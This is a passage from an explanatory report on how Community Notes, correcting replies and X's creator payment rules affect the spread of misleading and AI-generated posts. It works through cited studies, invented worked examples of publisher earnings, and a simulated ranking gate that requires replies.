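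X makes a note public when its helpfulness score reaches about 0.40, so a post whose note scored 0.41 should closely resemble one whose note scored 0.39. Renault and colleagues compared 575 posts just above this cut-off with 711 just below it. As a check, they also matched 1,700 pairs of posts whose earlier spread differed by no more than 1%, and found similar falls.

The largest study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), gathered minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts. It compared posts with public notes to similar posts without them, before and after the notes appeared.

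| Estimated fall | Slaughter and colleagues | Renault and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts, after the note | about 46% | 49% | 62% |
| Likes, after the note | about 44% | – | – |
| Replies, after the note | about 22% | 32% | – |
| Views, after the note | about 14% | – | – |
| Reposts, over the post's whole life | about 12% | 16% | – |
| Replies, over the post's whole life | about 7% | 12% | – |

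PNAS published a correction to the paper by Slaughter and colleagues in March 2026, so its exact figures may have changed slightly. Chuai and colleagues may have found a larger fall in reposts partly because their data run to June 2024. The fall grew from about 25% in the first two months after the US launch to about 70% after 21 months. It was also larger for posts with pictures or video (64%) than for those without (54%), which matters for AI-generated images. In the one randomised test, which X ran internally in 2021, reposts were 25–34% lower, according to Renault and colleagues.

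Replies, which have the higher weight, fell less than reposts in both studies that measured them. Adjusting Slaughter and colleagues' estimates for the fall in views shows that, after a note, each viewer was about 35% less likely to like the post and 37% less likely to repost it, but only about 9% less likely to reply.

In the earlier invented example, the mistaken post scored 0.0524 and the accurate one 0.0124. If a note reduced the mistaken post's probabilities by these amounts, its score would fall only to about 0.042, because most of the score came from replies. Seven more taps on "not interested" per 10,000 viewers would remove the rest of its lead. None of the three studies measured taps on that button.

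### How much of the spread comes first

A note reduces a post's total reposts by roughly the percentage drop after the note multiplied by the share of reposts that would otherwise still come. If a note halves the last quarter of a post's reposts, the total falls by about an eighth, which is close to what Slaughter and colleagues found.

Renault and colleagues found that half of a post's reposts came in the first five hours and 80% within 16 hours, while public notes took about 15.5 hours on average to appear. Chuai and colleagues found a median wait of 18.1 hours. Earlier notes reduced later reposts more, by 68% when they appeared four to eight hours after the post and by 46% when they appeared after 20 to 24 hours.

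Late notes may bring attention back to a post. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes attached 47 hours or more after a post were associated with more replies and views. One possible reason is that X notifies people who engaged with a post if it later receives a note, as Social Media Today reported, and some may return to look. Few people are still viewing most posts by then, so a large percentage increase could still represent few people.

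Most errors never get a public note. Only about one in ten proposed notes became public in Chuai and colleagues' data, and 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a public note. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 10% of a sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton received one, after 46 hours on average. AI systems now write some of the notes, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. These accounts can draft notes faster than people, but human raters still have to agree before a note appears.

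Notes also lead some users to delete their posts, which stops the posts from spreading. Renault and colleagues found that users deleted 15.8% of posts with notes just above the cut-off, compared with 8.6% just below it. University of Rochester researchers found that users were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes only contributors could see. Because researchers couldn't follow the spread of deleted posts, the falls in the table probably understate the effect of notes.

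A correction seems to have little effect on the corrected author's later posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed 6,349 accounts after their first correction. Their new posts drew fewer replies, but the weekly difference was clear only in the first week, and the accounts did not detectably post less misleading material.

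### No effect, and more anger

Two other studies appear to contradict these results. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that the launch of notes reduced reposts or likes on misleading posts. They compared posts from before and after X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, and worldwide that December.

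Chuai, Tian and colleagues measured each post's final total, including its spread before the note. Only about a tenth of the posts with proposed notes got a public one at the time. If a public note cuts a post's lifetime reposts by 16%, the average across all these posts falls by under 2%, which ordinary variation in popularity could easily hide. They also compared posts with and without public notes directly, again using final totals, and they too concluded that notes probably came too late to affect the early spread. Their result is therefore consistent with notes greatly reducing the few reposts still to come, but it is evidence that notes do not cure misinformation across the platform.

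*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites a less favourable result from a 2023 study by Wirtschafter and Majumder, in which users gained followers, likes and engagement after one of their posts received a note. The result is hard to interpret, because an author whose post has just spread widely might gain followers anyway.

Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, collected 2.2 million direct replies to 1,841 misleading posts from early in the worldwide programme. They used language models to estimate the emotions in each reply and looked for a sudden change when the note appeared. Anger rose by 13.2% and moral outrage, which they defined as anger multiplied by disgust, by 16%. The increases were larger for political posts.

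This doesn't mean that notes increase engagement. The study measured how angry the replies were, while Renault et al. and Slaughter et al. counted replies and found fewer. Both results can hold if fewer people reply after a note but those who do are angrier, and the ranker doesn't give angry replies more weight. On average, 82.2% of the replies already came before the note.

### Do correcting replies work?

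A reply can appear within minutes, well before a public note, but readers may not see it. X usually doesn't show replies in chronological order, so an early correction can end up far down a busy thread. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites an observational study in which 73% of the corrections people made on Twitter got no response, though some silent readers may still have learned from them.

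Seeing a correction tends to change what readers believe. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments in which 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany judged true and false news posts with and without corrections from ordinary users. Corrections made false posts seem less accurate and reduced engagement with them. There was no evidence that the strength of the correction mattered. But when a user wrongly called a true post false, people also believed it less and engaged with it less.

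Participants in such experiments see both the post and the correction, whereas people who see a popular post may not see a correction in its replies. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. On Facebook, people were more likely to delete their reshare of a rumour if somebody had commented with a link to a fact-check, though large rumours kept spreading. In another experiment, users who received a correction went on to share more slanted and toxic content.

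Nobody seems to have added correcting replies to a random set of posts and measured how far the posts then spread. The nearest evidence is mixed. In Donati and Song's Facebook experiment, hostile comments opposing a political cause raised engagement in real feeds. In the European experiments, factual corrections reduced engagement with false posts in an assessment task. A calm correction may discourage likes and shares while an argument draws more people in, but the two settings are too different to be sure.

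### Whether to stay silent

The usual case for ignoring a mistaken post is that a reply gives it reach. Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on how many viewers see the correction. Suppose a share *s* of the post's viewers see it, and it persuades a share *d* of those who would otherwise have believed the error. If the reply increases the audience by a proportion *g*, the number of people who believe the error falls only when

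(1 + g) × (1 − s × d) < 1

Suppose one viewer in ten sees a correcting reply, and it persuades 30% of those who see it and would otherwise have believed the error. The reply then reduces the number of people misled as long as it raises the post's audience by less than about 3%. If every viewer sees the correction, as with a public Community Note, and it persuades the same 30%, the audience could grow by about 43% before the note increased the number misled. These shares are invented, and the calculation treats every mistaken belief as equally harmful.

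One reply to a post that already has thousands of replies probably adds far less than 3% to its audience, because it is a single example among many in the ranker's training data. It also probably informs very few people. On a post with no replies, a correction is much easier to find, but it may also affect the post's reach more. One person's silence usually does little to limit a post's reach, because other people can still reply. It also leaves friendly comments unanswered, which Miskolczi suggested may be how a fake picture comes to seem real.

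A correction can also do harm by introducing an error to people who hadn't seen it. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) simulated how a rumour and its correction affected purchases during a toilet paper scare in Japan. Purchases stayed lower when only people who had already seen the rumour passed on the correction than when more than 0.16% of users passed it on. Readers who believed the correction could still decide to buy before others did, so the result may not apply to errors such as a wrong dose or date. But it supports correcting an error where people are already reading it rather than quoting it to a new audience.

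Someone who corrects a post in a reply can also tap "not interested", which should lower the post's score by more than the reply raises it. They can propose a Community Note too, though it will probably never become public.

A pharmacist's reply correcting a wrong dose is probably worth the small amount of reach it may add to the post, because the dose could hurt someone and few other readers would recognise the error. If a post puts Paris in Spain and the top comment already corrects it, another reply informs almost nobody.

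## The incentive to publish AI output unchecked

The person who posted the medicine list could have caught the wrong dose before the pharmacist did. Whether checking was worth the time depends on what the platform pays for views, how long a check takes and what happens to publishers who get things wrong.

### How X stopped paying for replies

X started sharing revenue with creators in July 2023 and has changed what it pays for three times since then.

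| From | What X paid for | Audience needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Advertisements shown among the replies to a creator's posts | 15 million impressions in three months, soon cut to 5 million |
| November 2024 | Engagement from Premium subscribers | 5 million impressions in three months |
| January 2026 | Views by Premium subscribers in their home feeds | 5 million impressions in three months |
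| September 2026 | The same views, but only of original posts | 500,000 home-feed impressions from verified users in 90 days |

X originally paid creators part of the revenue from advertisements it showed in their replies to other subscribers of Premium, its paid tier, according to The Independent's *X's 'Creator Revenue Sharing Program' gets 'totally pwned' by Vietnamese click farm*. A long thread of corrections therefore had room for more of these advertisements than a short thread of thanks. By October 2023, the columnist Dave Lee judged that "Hate is what truly juices the numbers" and described a site full of posts designed to get any response at all (quoted in Willison, 2023).

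X also made the scheme easier to join. Search Engine Land reported that X lowered the minimum payout from $50 to $10 when it cut the number of impressions required.

In October 2024 X announced that it would pay creators for engagement from Premium subscribers instead of for advertisements. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the change would take effect on 8 November and that up to 25% of subscription revenue would go to creators. An angry reply from a subscriber could still earn the post's author money.

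X cut this direct link in January 2026, when it stopped paying for replies and began paying only for views by Premium subscribers in their home feeds, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that about half of reply spam had come from people who organised in Telegram groups to exploit the payments. In August, X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* page still described the scheme as a reward for "meaningful interactions and conversation", a phrase similar to Facebook's from 2018.

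X closed that scheme on 7 September 2026 and opened its successor, the *Original Content Rewards Program*, to existing members the next day. Each subscriber counts once per post, and only if at least half of the post was visible in the home feed. Applicants need a Premium subscription, 500 verified followers and the impressions in the table. X bars accounts belonging to political or government organisations. The program pays every two weeks once a creator has earned at least $30. Akdogan (2026), in *X Original Content Rewards*, described the same basic terms in late November.

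A correction can now earn a post's author money only if it leads the ranker to show the post to more subscribers. Social Media Today puts subscribers at fewer than 1% of X's users, so a post can spread widely among angry people and still earn very little.

### What a view is worth

The Independent cited a 2025 estimate that X paid about $8 per million impressions. At that rate, an account that just met the old threshold would have earned about $40 in three months. X has since more than doubled the pool of money and narrowed which views count, and it hasn't published a rate, so the estimate is now only a rough guide. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (Zvi, 2026) mentions a user who spends about half of a working week on the site and earns $400 every two weeks, which is $10 an hour if that means 20 hours a week.

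YouTube can pay far more. Its owner, Google, pays channels according to how many people watch their videos and see the advertisements. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* includes an interview with Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a student in the Philippines who makes AI videos about a kitten and its muscular father. In his best month, May 2025, he earned $9,000, more than he expected to make in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. He makes one or two clips a day and each takes an hour or two, so he earned roughly $70 to $290 an hour that month. He said adding popular AI-generated meme characters to the videos had increased his income.

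Facebook has paid creators bonuses that depended on comments as well as likes and shares. The journalist Max Read called this "a slop subsidy" because it rewarded strange AI images. Under such a bonus, a comment pointing out a mistake adds to the creator's earnings even if it brings no new viewers.

Views don't always bring money. SmarterArticles' *Fruit Love Island and Dickens* (2026) describes an AI-generated dating show about fruit, which an anonymous TikTok account launched in March 2026. It passed 300 million views and gained more than three million followers in nine days. The creator gave up after 15 days, blaming hate and a lack of revenue. Press reports probably make AI content look more profitable than it usually is, since journalists have more reason to interview somebody who made $9,000 in a month than somebody who made nothing.

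### Ten unchecked posts or two checked ones

For a publisher who lives on views, the choice comes down to

earnings per hour = (posts per hour × views per post × pay per view) − expected loss from penalties

The example below is invented, except for the pay rate of $8 per million views. The publisher needs six minutes to generate and post something, and another 24 minutes to check it properly.

| | Unchecked | Checked |
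|---|---|---|
| Posts per hour | 10 | 2 |
| Views per post | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Pay per post | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings per hour before penalties | $2.00 | $0.40 |

Checking is more profitable only if penalties cost the careless publisher more than $1.60 an hour, or 80% of their earnings. This percentage doesn't depend on the pay per view. At $80 per million views, both publishers would earn ten times as much, and penalties would still have to take more than 80% of the careless publisher's earnings.

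Withholding pay for individual bad posts can't take away that much. If a quarter of the unchecked posts contained errors, roughly Claude Sonnet 5's error rate without web search, and the platform caught and refused to pay for every one, the publisher would still earn $1.50 an hour. Real detection is far weaker. X pays nothing for a post with a public Community Note, but only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's study had one, even though users had questioned them all. If notes caught the same share of this publisher's errors, the publisher would lose less than two cents an hour.

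Suspending the account is a stronger penalty. If X stopped paying a careless publisher for 90 days each time it caught them, checking would be more profitable only if X caught them, on average, within about 23 days of each return. The publisher would then be paid less than a fifth of the time, which cancels the advantage of publishing five times as much. A permanent ban would also have to come fairly quickly, because the unchecked account earns as much in 73 days as the checked one does in a year. These figures assume that the publisher can't open another account.

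A fast AI checker would change the result more than most penalties could. If a second model could check each post in one minute, the publisher could still publish more than eight posts an hour, and checking would earn more than not checking once penalties reached 14% of the unchecked account's earnings.

The share of time saved by skipping checks also depends on what the publisher makes. Garilao's clips take an hour or two each to make, so a six-minute check would add little to the work. For a clip that takes 90 minutes, checking would raise earnings per hour once penalties exceeded about 6% of unchecked earnings. The temptation to skip checking is strongest for text and single images, which take almost no time to generate.

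### If errors raise views, or lower them

The next table uses the same invented publisher, with errors in a quarter of the unchecked posts. Only the number of people who see the posts with errors differs.

| Views of a post with an error, compared with one without | Unchecked earnings per hour | Share that penalties must take before checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | 73% |
| Half | $1.75 | 77% |
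| The same | $2.00 | 80% |
| Four times | $3.50 | 89% |

In every row, the publisher does better by skipping the check. Even if nobody sees the posts with errors, skipping it still yields seven or eight sound posts an hour, compared with two when each post is checked. The time saved is therefore enough to explain why people publish AI output unread, even if mistakes attract no attention. Extra replies from people correcting the mistakes would strengthen the incentive but aren't its main source.

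The effect of errors on views matters more when each extra post adds fewer views. X lowers the scores of several posts by one author in the same batch, and an author's followers have limited time. Suppose ten posts together reach only 20% more people than two. If errors don't affect views, the unchecked account earns $0.48 an hour, and checking earns more once penalties take 17% of that. If nobody sees the posts with errors, unchecked earnings fall to $0.36, so checking earns more even without penalties. If those posts get four times the views, unchecked earnings rise to $0.84, and penalties would have to take 52% for checking to earn more.

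Errors can also reduce the audience for an author's other posts, because annoyed readers may mute or block the account. In the original example, checking would be worthwhile only if muting and blocking cut the views of every post by more than 80%. Errors would also damage the reputation of a hospital or a newspaper.

The formula leaves out harm to readers. If someone takes twice the safe dose of a medicine because of an error in a post, the harm doesn't affect the publisher unless a platform or a court imposes a penalty.

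### Publishers who produce in volume

One of the best-documented publishers of AI-written threads is a man who posts on X as BIGBEN and describes himself as a 21-year-old trader in Nigeria. His threads are first-person melodramas in which a wronged narrator triumphs. In one, a nine-year-old walks into a federal courtroom and clears his mother's name with a hidden recording. He told a journalist that some stories came from things people had told him, but that he used AI to write them, prompting Grok or ChatGPT when he needed a new one. One opening post drew 1.5 million views in two days. X pays him every two weeks, usually no more than about $700.

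At $8 per million views, 1.5 million views would bring in $12, and a $700 payment would need almost 88 million. Either his account gets a very large audience or X now pays well above the 2025 estimate. In both cases, he has more reason to write another story than to spend an hour improving the last one.

The stories are made up, so checking wouldn't fix them. BIGBEN's income is good evidence that quickly made AI text earns money from views, but poor evidence that factual mistakes do.

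In May 2025, X sued eight men working from an office in Hanoi and 25 people it had not yet identified, according to The Independent, which obtained the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Sues Vietnamese Men in RICO Suit Over Bot Manipulation* (2025) reports that X filed the suit in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. X alleges that the defendants opened accounts with stolen identities, filled them with computer-generated posts and had the accounts like and repost one another's content, so they didn't need human readers. The money they made allegedly passed through at least 125 American bank accounts in more than 1,700 transactions. X also accuses the men of selling their software and methods, including a script called the "XGPT Tool".

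If X's description is right, the group could replace any account it lost, so suspending accounts one at a time would have had little effect. The group also had no reason to care whether the posts were accurate, interesting or even annoying, since software supplied the engagement.

In March 2026, AI-generated videos of Iranian missiles hitting Israel spread on X. One showed missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem, and users shared it thousands of times. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) reports that users had corrected the video with a Community Note, but the account that posted it remained eligible for payouts.

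### Replies written by AI

Publishers don't have to wait for people to reply, because AI can write replies too. Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging site, has its own CommentRobot, which uses a language model to comment publicly on users' posts. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov studied more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, concentrating on each user's first encounter with the bot. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), posts that received a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

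Much of the extra discussion was among people in the thread, not with the bot. Relevant comments with social cues prompted more of this discussion. The bot tended to choose less active users, although active users gained more from its comments. Authors who received a comment didn't post more often afterward.

The bot chose which posts to comment on, so comparing those posts with others could confuse the effect of its comments with the effect of its choices. The researchers used statistical methods intended to separate the two. They also ran a randomised online experiment with 348 active Weibo users, and say it supported their findings. The results come from an openly operated bot whose comments were mostly new to the people receiving them, and users might respond less after months of such comments.

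In *When the Humor Comes from a Bot*, Lan, Tang and Li (2025) found that across 18,601 posts on a Chinese platform, humorous comments written by AI drew more engagement than those written by people, mostly because users interacted directly with the comments. The study was observational, so the AI comments may have appeared under livelier posts. Still, it is some evidence that people don't ignore a comment once they know a machine wrote it.

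Replies like these can also start a conversation, so a publisher who can generate the first few comments has less need to plant a mistake. They could even generate an objection to an accurate post, since Donati and Song found that opposing comments raised engagement by about 45%. X forbids members of its payment scheme from artificially generating comments, likes or views. Its ranker also learns mainly which kinds of user reply to a post, so replies from a network of bots might do little more than get the post recommended to other bots, but human replies to a bot's comment would count like any others.

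People have also made money directly from AI replies. Akdogan notes that under the old rules a sharp reply beneath a large account's post could earn more than a thoughtful original post. In March 2026, two months after X said it had stopped paying for replies, Bier was still complaining that revenue sharing was "eviscerating the reply section". According to his figures, reported in Tech-ish's *Nigeria and South Africa lead in X (Twitter) reply spam* (2026), users whom X paid were twice as likely to be flagged as spam as unpaid users, and 100 times as likely when they replied to a post from another country. These figures come from one side of a dispute, count reports of spam rather than confirmed cases, and do not separate AI-written replies from those that people typed.

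Zvi also quotes Bier as saying that the most "deranged & divisive" replies generally came from home internet connections in the United States, with no sign that the people posting them were hiding their location. If so, most of the anger under provocative posts is probably genuine, even though some of the publishers profiting from it live in other countries.

### Rules that take away the payment

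During 2026 X tried to make low-quality posts unprofitable without removing them. Bier's stated policy is that X will not restrict anyone's reach over such posts but will refuse to pay for manipulation. (X and other platforms have also changed their rankings, and labels can lower a post's rank.)

In April X cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material, to 60% of their previous level. Social Media Today reports that part of the revenue would go to the original authors instead. Bier promised a further 20-point cut in the next payment cycle.

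In July, X changed how it handles engagement bait, such as promises to follow everyone who replies. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that anyone who asks for engagement three or more times loses their payments, and X's policy team then considers suspending the account. X uses Grok to find these posts. It also improved its detection of copied posts and said it had found 1.5 million of them in a single payment cycle.

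A post with a mistake breaks neither of these rules. It doesn't ask for replies, even if its author knows it will get them, and it may be entirely original. Aggregators lose money for copying even accurate reports, but that penalty doesn't apply to someone who writes an inaccurate report from scratch.

Under the September terms, X won't pay for a post that contains disinformation or misleading content, or for one with a public Community Note. The terms don't require an intention to mislead, so in principle they cover careless mistakes, but in practice X has to find a mistake before it can withhold payment.

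The terms also exclude content "created or posted using automated means". Read literally, this would stop payments for all AI-written posts, so ten unchecked posts would earn no more than two checked ones. Social Media Today pointed out that AI images and videos would technically qualify as automated, but X had not mentioned AI in this rule. X also suspends payments for 90 days to anyone who posts an AI-generated video of armed conflict without disclosing that it is AI, and permanently after another violation. X would have little need for that rule if it already refused to pay for anything made by AI. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls the disclosure rule notably narrow, since it covers only paid creators and one kind of video.

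*X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) quotes Allegra Jacchia, who leads creator products at X's parent company, as saying that the new programme should reward "quality over quantity". But payment still rises with every qualifying view, so a publisher earns more by making more posts that pass as original. *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a newer, invitation-only pilot that pays a bonus for 15 original short videos posted on 15 different days.

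YouTube has targeted volume more directly. In 2025 it widened the category of content that it denies revenue from "repetitive" to "inauthentic", which includes anything mass-produced. A YouTube spokesman called this a minor clarification. Casey Fiesler, a University of Colorado professor who studies technology policy, told NPR that nothing in the change explicitly targeted AI. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that YouTube was cutting payouts for AI-generated content, and that its algorithm was also hurting some legitimate creators.

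Rules against mass production target the advantage in the worked example, since they penalise the tenth post in an hour whether or not it contains an error. They can also remove popular content. TikTok removed 12 of the 22 episodes of the fruit dating show, reportedly as low-quality AI content, although millions of people had chosen to watch it. Its creator blamed users who had reported the account as spam.

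### Carelessness and deliberate error

Some publishers carelessly post AI-written lists without reading them. Others know that some of their posts are wrong but don't think it worth finding out which. Still others deliberately ask a model to misspell a word so that people will comment. All three groups have an incentive to skip checking, but only the third depends on mistakes attracting attention.

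The documented cases give little evidence of which of these is most common. The lawsuit alleges that the defendants meant to deceive X, which is different from planting mistakes for readers. BIGBEN invents stories on purpose, but the published account of his work doesn't suggest that he wants corrections. The report on the missile video doesn't reveal whether the person who posted it knew it was fake.

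Zvi comes closest to describing the deliberate tactic from experience. He writes that his viral posts have always been "at least a little bit toxic" and have left people room to tell him he is wrong. But a writer can invite disagreement without making a factual error, and Zvi is one writer judging his own successes.

The pattern of mistakes could help distinguish careless publishers from those who plant errors. Careless publishers should make errors of all kinds, including many that hardly anyone notices, and fewer as AI models improve. Those who plant errors should favour obvious ones, such as a misspelt sign, and keep making them however good the models get. Their responses to corrections might differ too, because someone who made an honest mistake has some reason to fix it. But leaving an error in place is weak evidence that it was planted, since a publisher who posts ten times an hour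 may never read the comments. In the study by Renault and colleagues, most posts stayed up even after receiving a public Community Note.

Publishers who make mistakes by accident may start making them on purpose if they see that hostile comments bring in money. Garilao told NPR that comments calling his videos AI slop used to upset him, and that he now answers them with a heart and thanks people for their engagement. No one has reported that he puts mistakes in his videos to get more of these comments, but a publisher who learns that hostile comments do no harm has less reason to avoid mistakes. Platforms could look for this change in their records by checking whether accounts make obvious errors more often after one has brought in money.

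## How far low-quality content gains

Unchecked posts earn money only if the ranker shows them to people. If a heavy weight on replies favours poor content, poor content should draw more replies than good content. Li and Gao tested a version of this idea on X and found that posts linking to unreliable publishers drew fewer replies than posts linking to mainstream ones. Studies of misleading posts and of AI-generated posts have had different results, partly because an unreliable publisher, a false claim and an AI-made picture are different things.

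### Replies to reliable and unreliable publishers

Li and Gao analyzed 40.3 million posts that 4.3 million accounts published about the US election between May and November 2024. They labeled a post low-credibility if all the rated sites it linked to were on Iffy+, a combined list of publishers that fact-checkers or media raters consider unreliable. They labeled it high-credibility if all those sites were on a list of mainstream news outlets. Only one post in ten contained a link, and about 2.2% of all posts received either label.

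High-credibility posts drew more engagement overall, so the researchers compared posts that had drawn the same total.

| Average per post | Low-credibility (3,116 posts) | High-credibility (6,853 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

People reposted links to unreliable sites more readily but replied to them less. Because Twitter's 2023 formula favoured replies over reposts, this should have lowered unreliable publishers' scores. It did so in a copy of the ranker that Li and Gao trained, where the low-credibility posts in the table scored 3.94 on average and the high-credibility posts 4.42.

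Account size may explain part of the difference. In the same election posts, engagement leaned towards replies for accounts with many followers and away from replies for posts with a low-credibility link, and the first tendency was more than twice as strong as the second. Mainstream outlets usually have large followings, and Li and Gao matched the posts on engagement but not on followers.

### Changing the weights in a simulated feed

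Li and Gao could not test changes to X's weights, so they built a simulation. They trained a neural network, of the type Twitter published in 2023, to use 18 facts about a post and its author to predict whether the post would draw a like, a repost, a reply or a quote. They combined the predictions using Twitter's weights, adding a weight of 2 for quotes because Twitter had not published one.

The simulation then assigned views to each post based on its score. A post with the median score got about 101 views, and a post with twice that score got twice as many. The simulation drew likes, reposts, replies and quotes at random, in line with the predictions, and left about 78% of posts with no response, as in the real data. Li and Gao ran each scoring rule 100 times on the same 5,000 posts, half from each group. As a check, they compared the simulated views of 18,884 labelled posts with X's own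 view counts. Low-credibility posts got 22.1% of the simulated views and 20.6% of the real ones.

Li and Gao define the gap between the two groups as the average views of low-credibility posts minus the average views of high-credibility posts. Among those 18,884 posts, a low-credibility post had only about a third as many real views as a high-credibility one, so the gap was negative to begin with. The rules that Li and Gao describe as "narrowing the gap" therefore put unreliable publishers further behind. In the table, a positive number means that unreliable publishers gained on mainstream outlets.

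| Change to the 2023 formula | Change in low-credibility views per post, relative to high-credibility posts |
|---|---|
| Halve the weight of a reply | +1.5 |
| Use the August 2026 weights | +0.8, not clearly different from zero |
| Add a gate that requires predicted replies or quotes | −37.8 |

Halving the reply weight slightly raised unreliable publishers' share of views. It should have lowered that share if the reply weight were what spread their posts. X's actual cut to the reply weight made no detectable difference, probably in part because X also gave quotes as much weight as replies, and high-credibility posts draw more of both.

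Li and Gao then tried 2,083 combinations of weights. About three quarters of them helped unreliable publishers, and only 1% hurt them at least half as much as the gate did. Counting only replies and quotes hurt them, but only 7% as much as the gate did. Counting only likes and reposts helped them considerably, so those are the reactions to worry about for this kind of poor content.

### A gate that requires replies

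The gate is Li and Gao's proposed remedy. It leaves the weights alone and multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how many replies and quotes the ranker expects:

gated score = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / scale)

Here S is the ordinary score, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes, 13.5 × P(reply) + 2 × P(quote). The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold θ sets how much S_slow a post needs, and the scale sets how sharply the gate opens. Li and Gao mainly used θ = 1 and a scale of 0.5. With those settings, a post with no predicted replies or quotes keeps 12% of its score, one at the threshold keeps half, and one with an S_slow of 2 keeps 88%. Likes therefore no longer make up for a lack of replies at a fixed rate.

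The gate does not use information about which publisher a post links to. It reduced the scores of 63% of low-credibility posts by more than half, compared with 47% of high-credibility posts, because the ranker predicted fewer replies to low-credibility posts. When the researchers built a similar gate that required likes and reposts instead, it did less to hold back unreliable publishers.

The figure of 38 views per post overstates the gate's effect. The simulation measures each score against the median, and the gate lowers so many scores that the posts it lets through gain many extra views. With total views held constant, the low-credibility posts' share fell by 5%, for example from 20% of all views to 19%. Raising θ to 2 increased the fall to about 8%. More than 98% of the highest-scoring fifth of posts stayed the same at either setting, and the expected engagement per view rose.

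The same gate would help a post whose visible error draws corrections. In the earlier invented example, the mistaken post scored about ten times as high as the accurate one under the 2023 weights. Its S_slow was 0.162, based on a 1.2% chance of a reply, and the accurate post's was 0.027. The gate needs a lower threshold here because one viewer's chance of replying is much smaller than the chances in Li and Gao's simulation. With θ = 0.1 and a scale of 0.05, the mistaken post would keep 78% of its score and the accurate one 19%, so the mistaken post would score about 41 times as high.

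### Misleading claims

Li and Gao checked whether the gate also worked against individual false claims, and it did not. A language model rated the claims in 400 of the labelled posts without knowing how credible their sources were. The gate moved the misleading posts down slightly less than the others. They repeated the test on 851 posts that had at least one Community Note, and the notes rated 805 of these posts as misleading. The posts with notes relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would have moved them down slightly less too.

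This is the only result in the paper that supports the idea that falsehood spreads through replies, and the support is fairly weak. Community Notes contributors may be more likely to notice a post when people are already arguing under it, and they may write more notes about well-known accounts, whose posts draw a larger share of replies anyway. Li and Gao did not check whether any of the replies were corrections.

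They also tried two stricter formulas, but neither reliably identified misleading posts from predicted engagement. They concluded that predicted engagement carries little information about whether a claim is true. A classifier that judged the wording of posts did better, but at full strength it undid the gate's effect on unreliable publishers, because the posts it flagged tended not to depend on likes and reposts. At a low setting, the classifier and the gate worked together, although 400 posts are too few to show how well this would work on a real platform.

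The simulation leaves out several things that matter for posts with mistakes. Its predictions use facts about the post and its author but none about the viewer, so it can't direct an error to people who enjoy correcting errors, as X's real ranker might. The ranker also doesn't learn from the simulated replies, so the simulation can't show angry replies leading to more angry replies. Li and Gao treat every reply as a thoughtful response, but the false vaccine tweets that Ma and colleagues studied also drew insults. Because the labels are assigned to publishers, an unreliable site's correct report counts as low-credibility, while a mainstream outlet's mistake counts as high-credibility. The data also doesn't identify which posts are AI-generated.

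### How people can reply in anger and still reply less to poor sources

Mochon and Schwartz found that people comment more on political posts they oppose, which seems to conflict with Li and Gao's finding. Both can be true if the two kinds of publisher reach different audiences.

The numbers below are invented, with the audiences chosen to bring the last row close to Li and Gao's figures. Suppose sympathetic viewers repost 2% of the posts they see and reply to 0.4%, while hostile viewers repost none and reply to 1.6%. The unreliable publisher mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and the mainstream outlet reaches a more mixed audience.

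| Per 10,000 viewers | Unreliable publisher | Mainstream outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic viewers | 7,500 | 5,500 |
| Hostile viewers | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Reposts | 150 | 110 |
| Replies from sympathetic viewers | 30 | 22 |
| Replies from hostile viewers | 40 | 72 |
| Replies as a share of replies and reposts | 32% | 46% |

In this example, every viewer is four times as likely to reply to an opposing post, yet the mainstream outlet gets the larger share of replies because more opponents see its posts. About three quarters of those replies are hostile, so the weight on replies would reward the outlet largely for annoying people. Li and Gao did not study who replied or what they wrote, so their data can't show whether this happened.

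The example also suggests that an unreliable publisher could start to gain from replies if the ranker showed its posts to more opponents. Its reposts would fall and its replies would rise. X's feed might do this for some people, since Epstein and colleagues found that Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values.

### AI-generated misinformation

AI-made falsehoods seem to spread further than other falsehoods on X. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 misleading posts with public Community Notes from January 2023 to January 2025. Using a language model to classify the notes, they identified 6,024 posts (7.3%) that a note described as containing AI-generated material.

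| AI-generated posts compared with other misleading posts | Simple average | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40% more | 12% more |
| Reposts | 17% more | 16% more |
| Likes | 48% more | 19% more |

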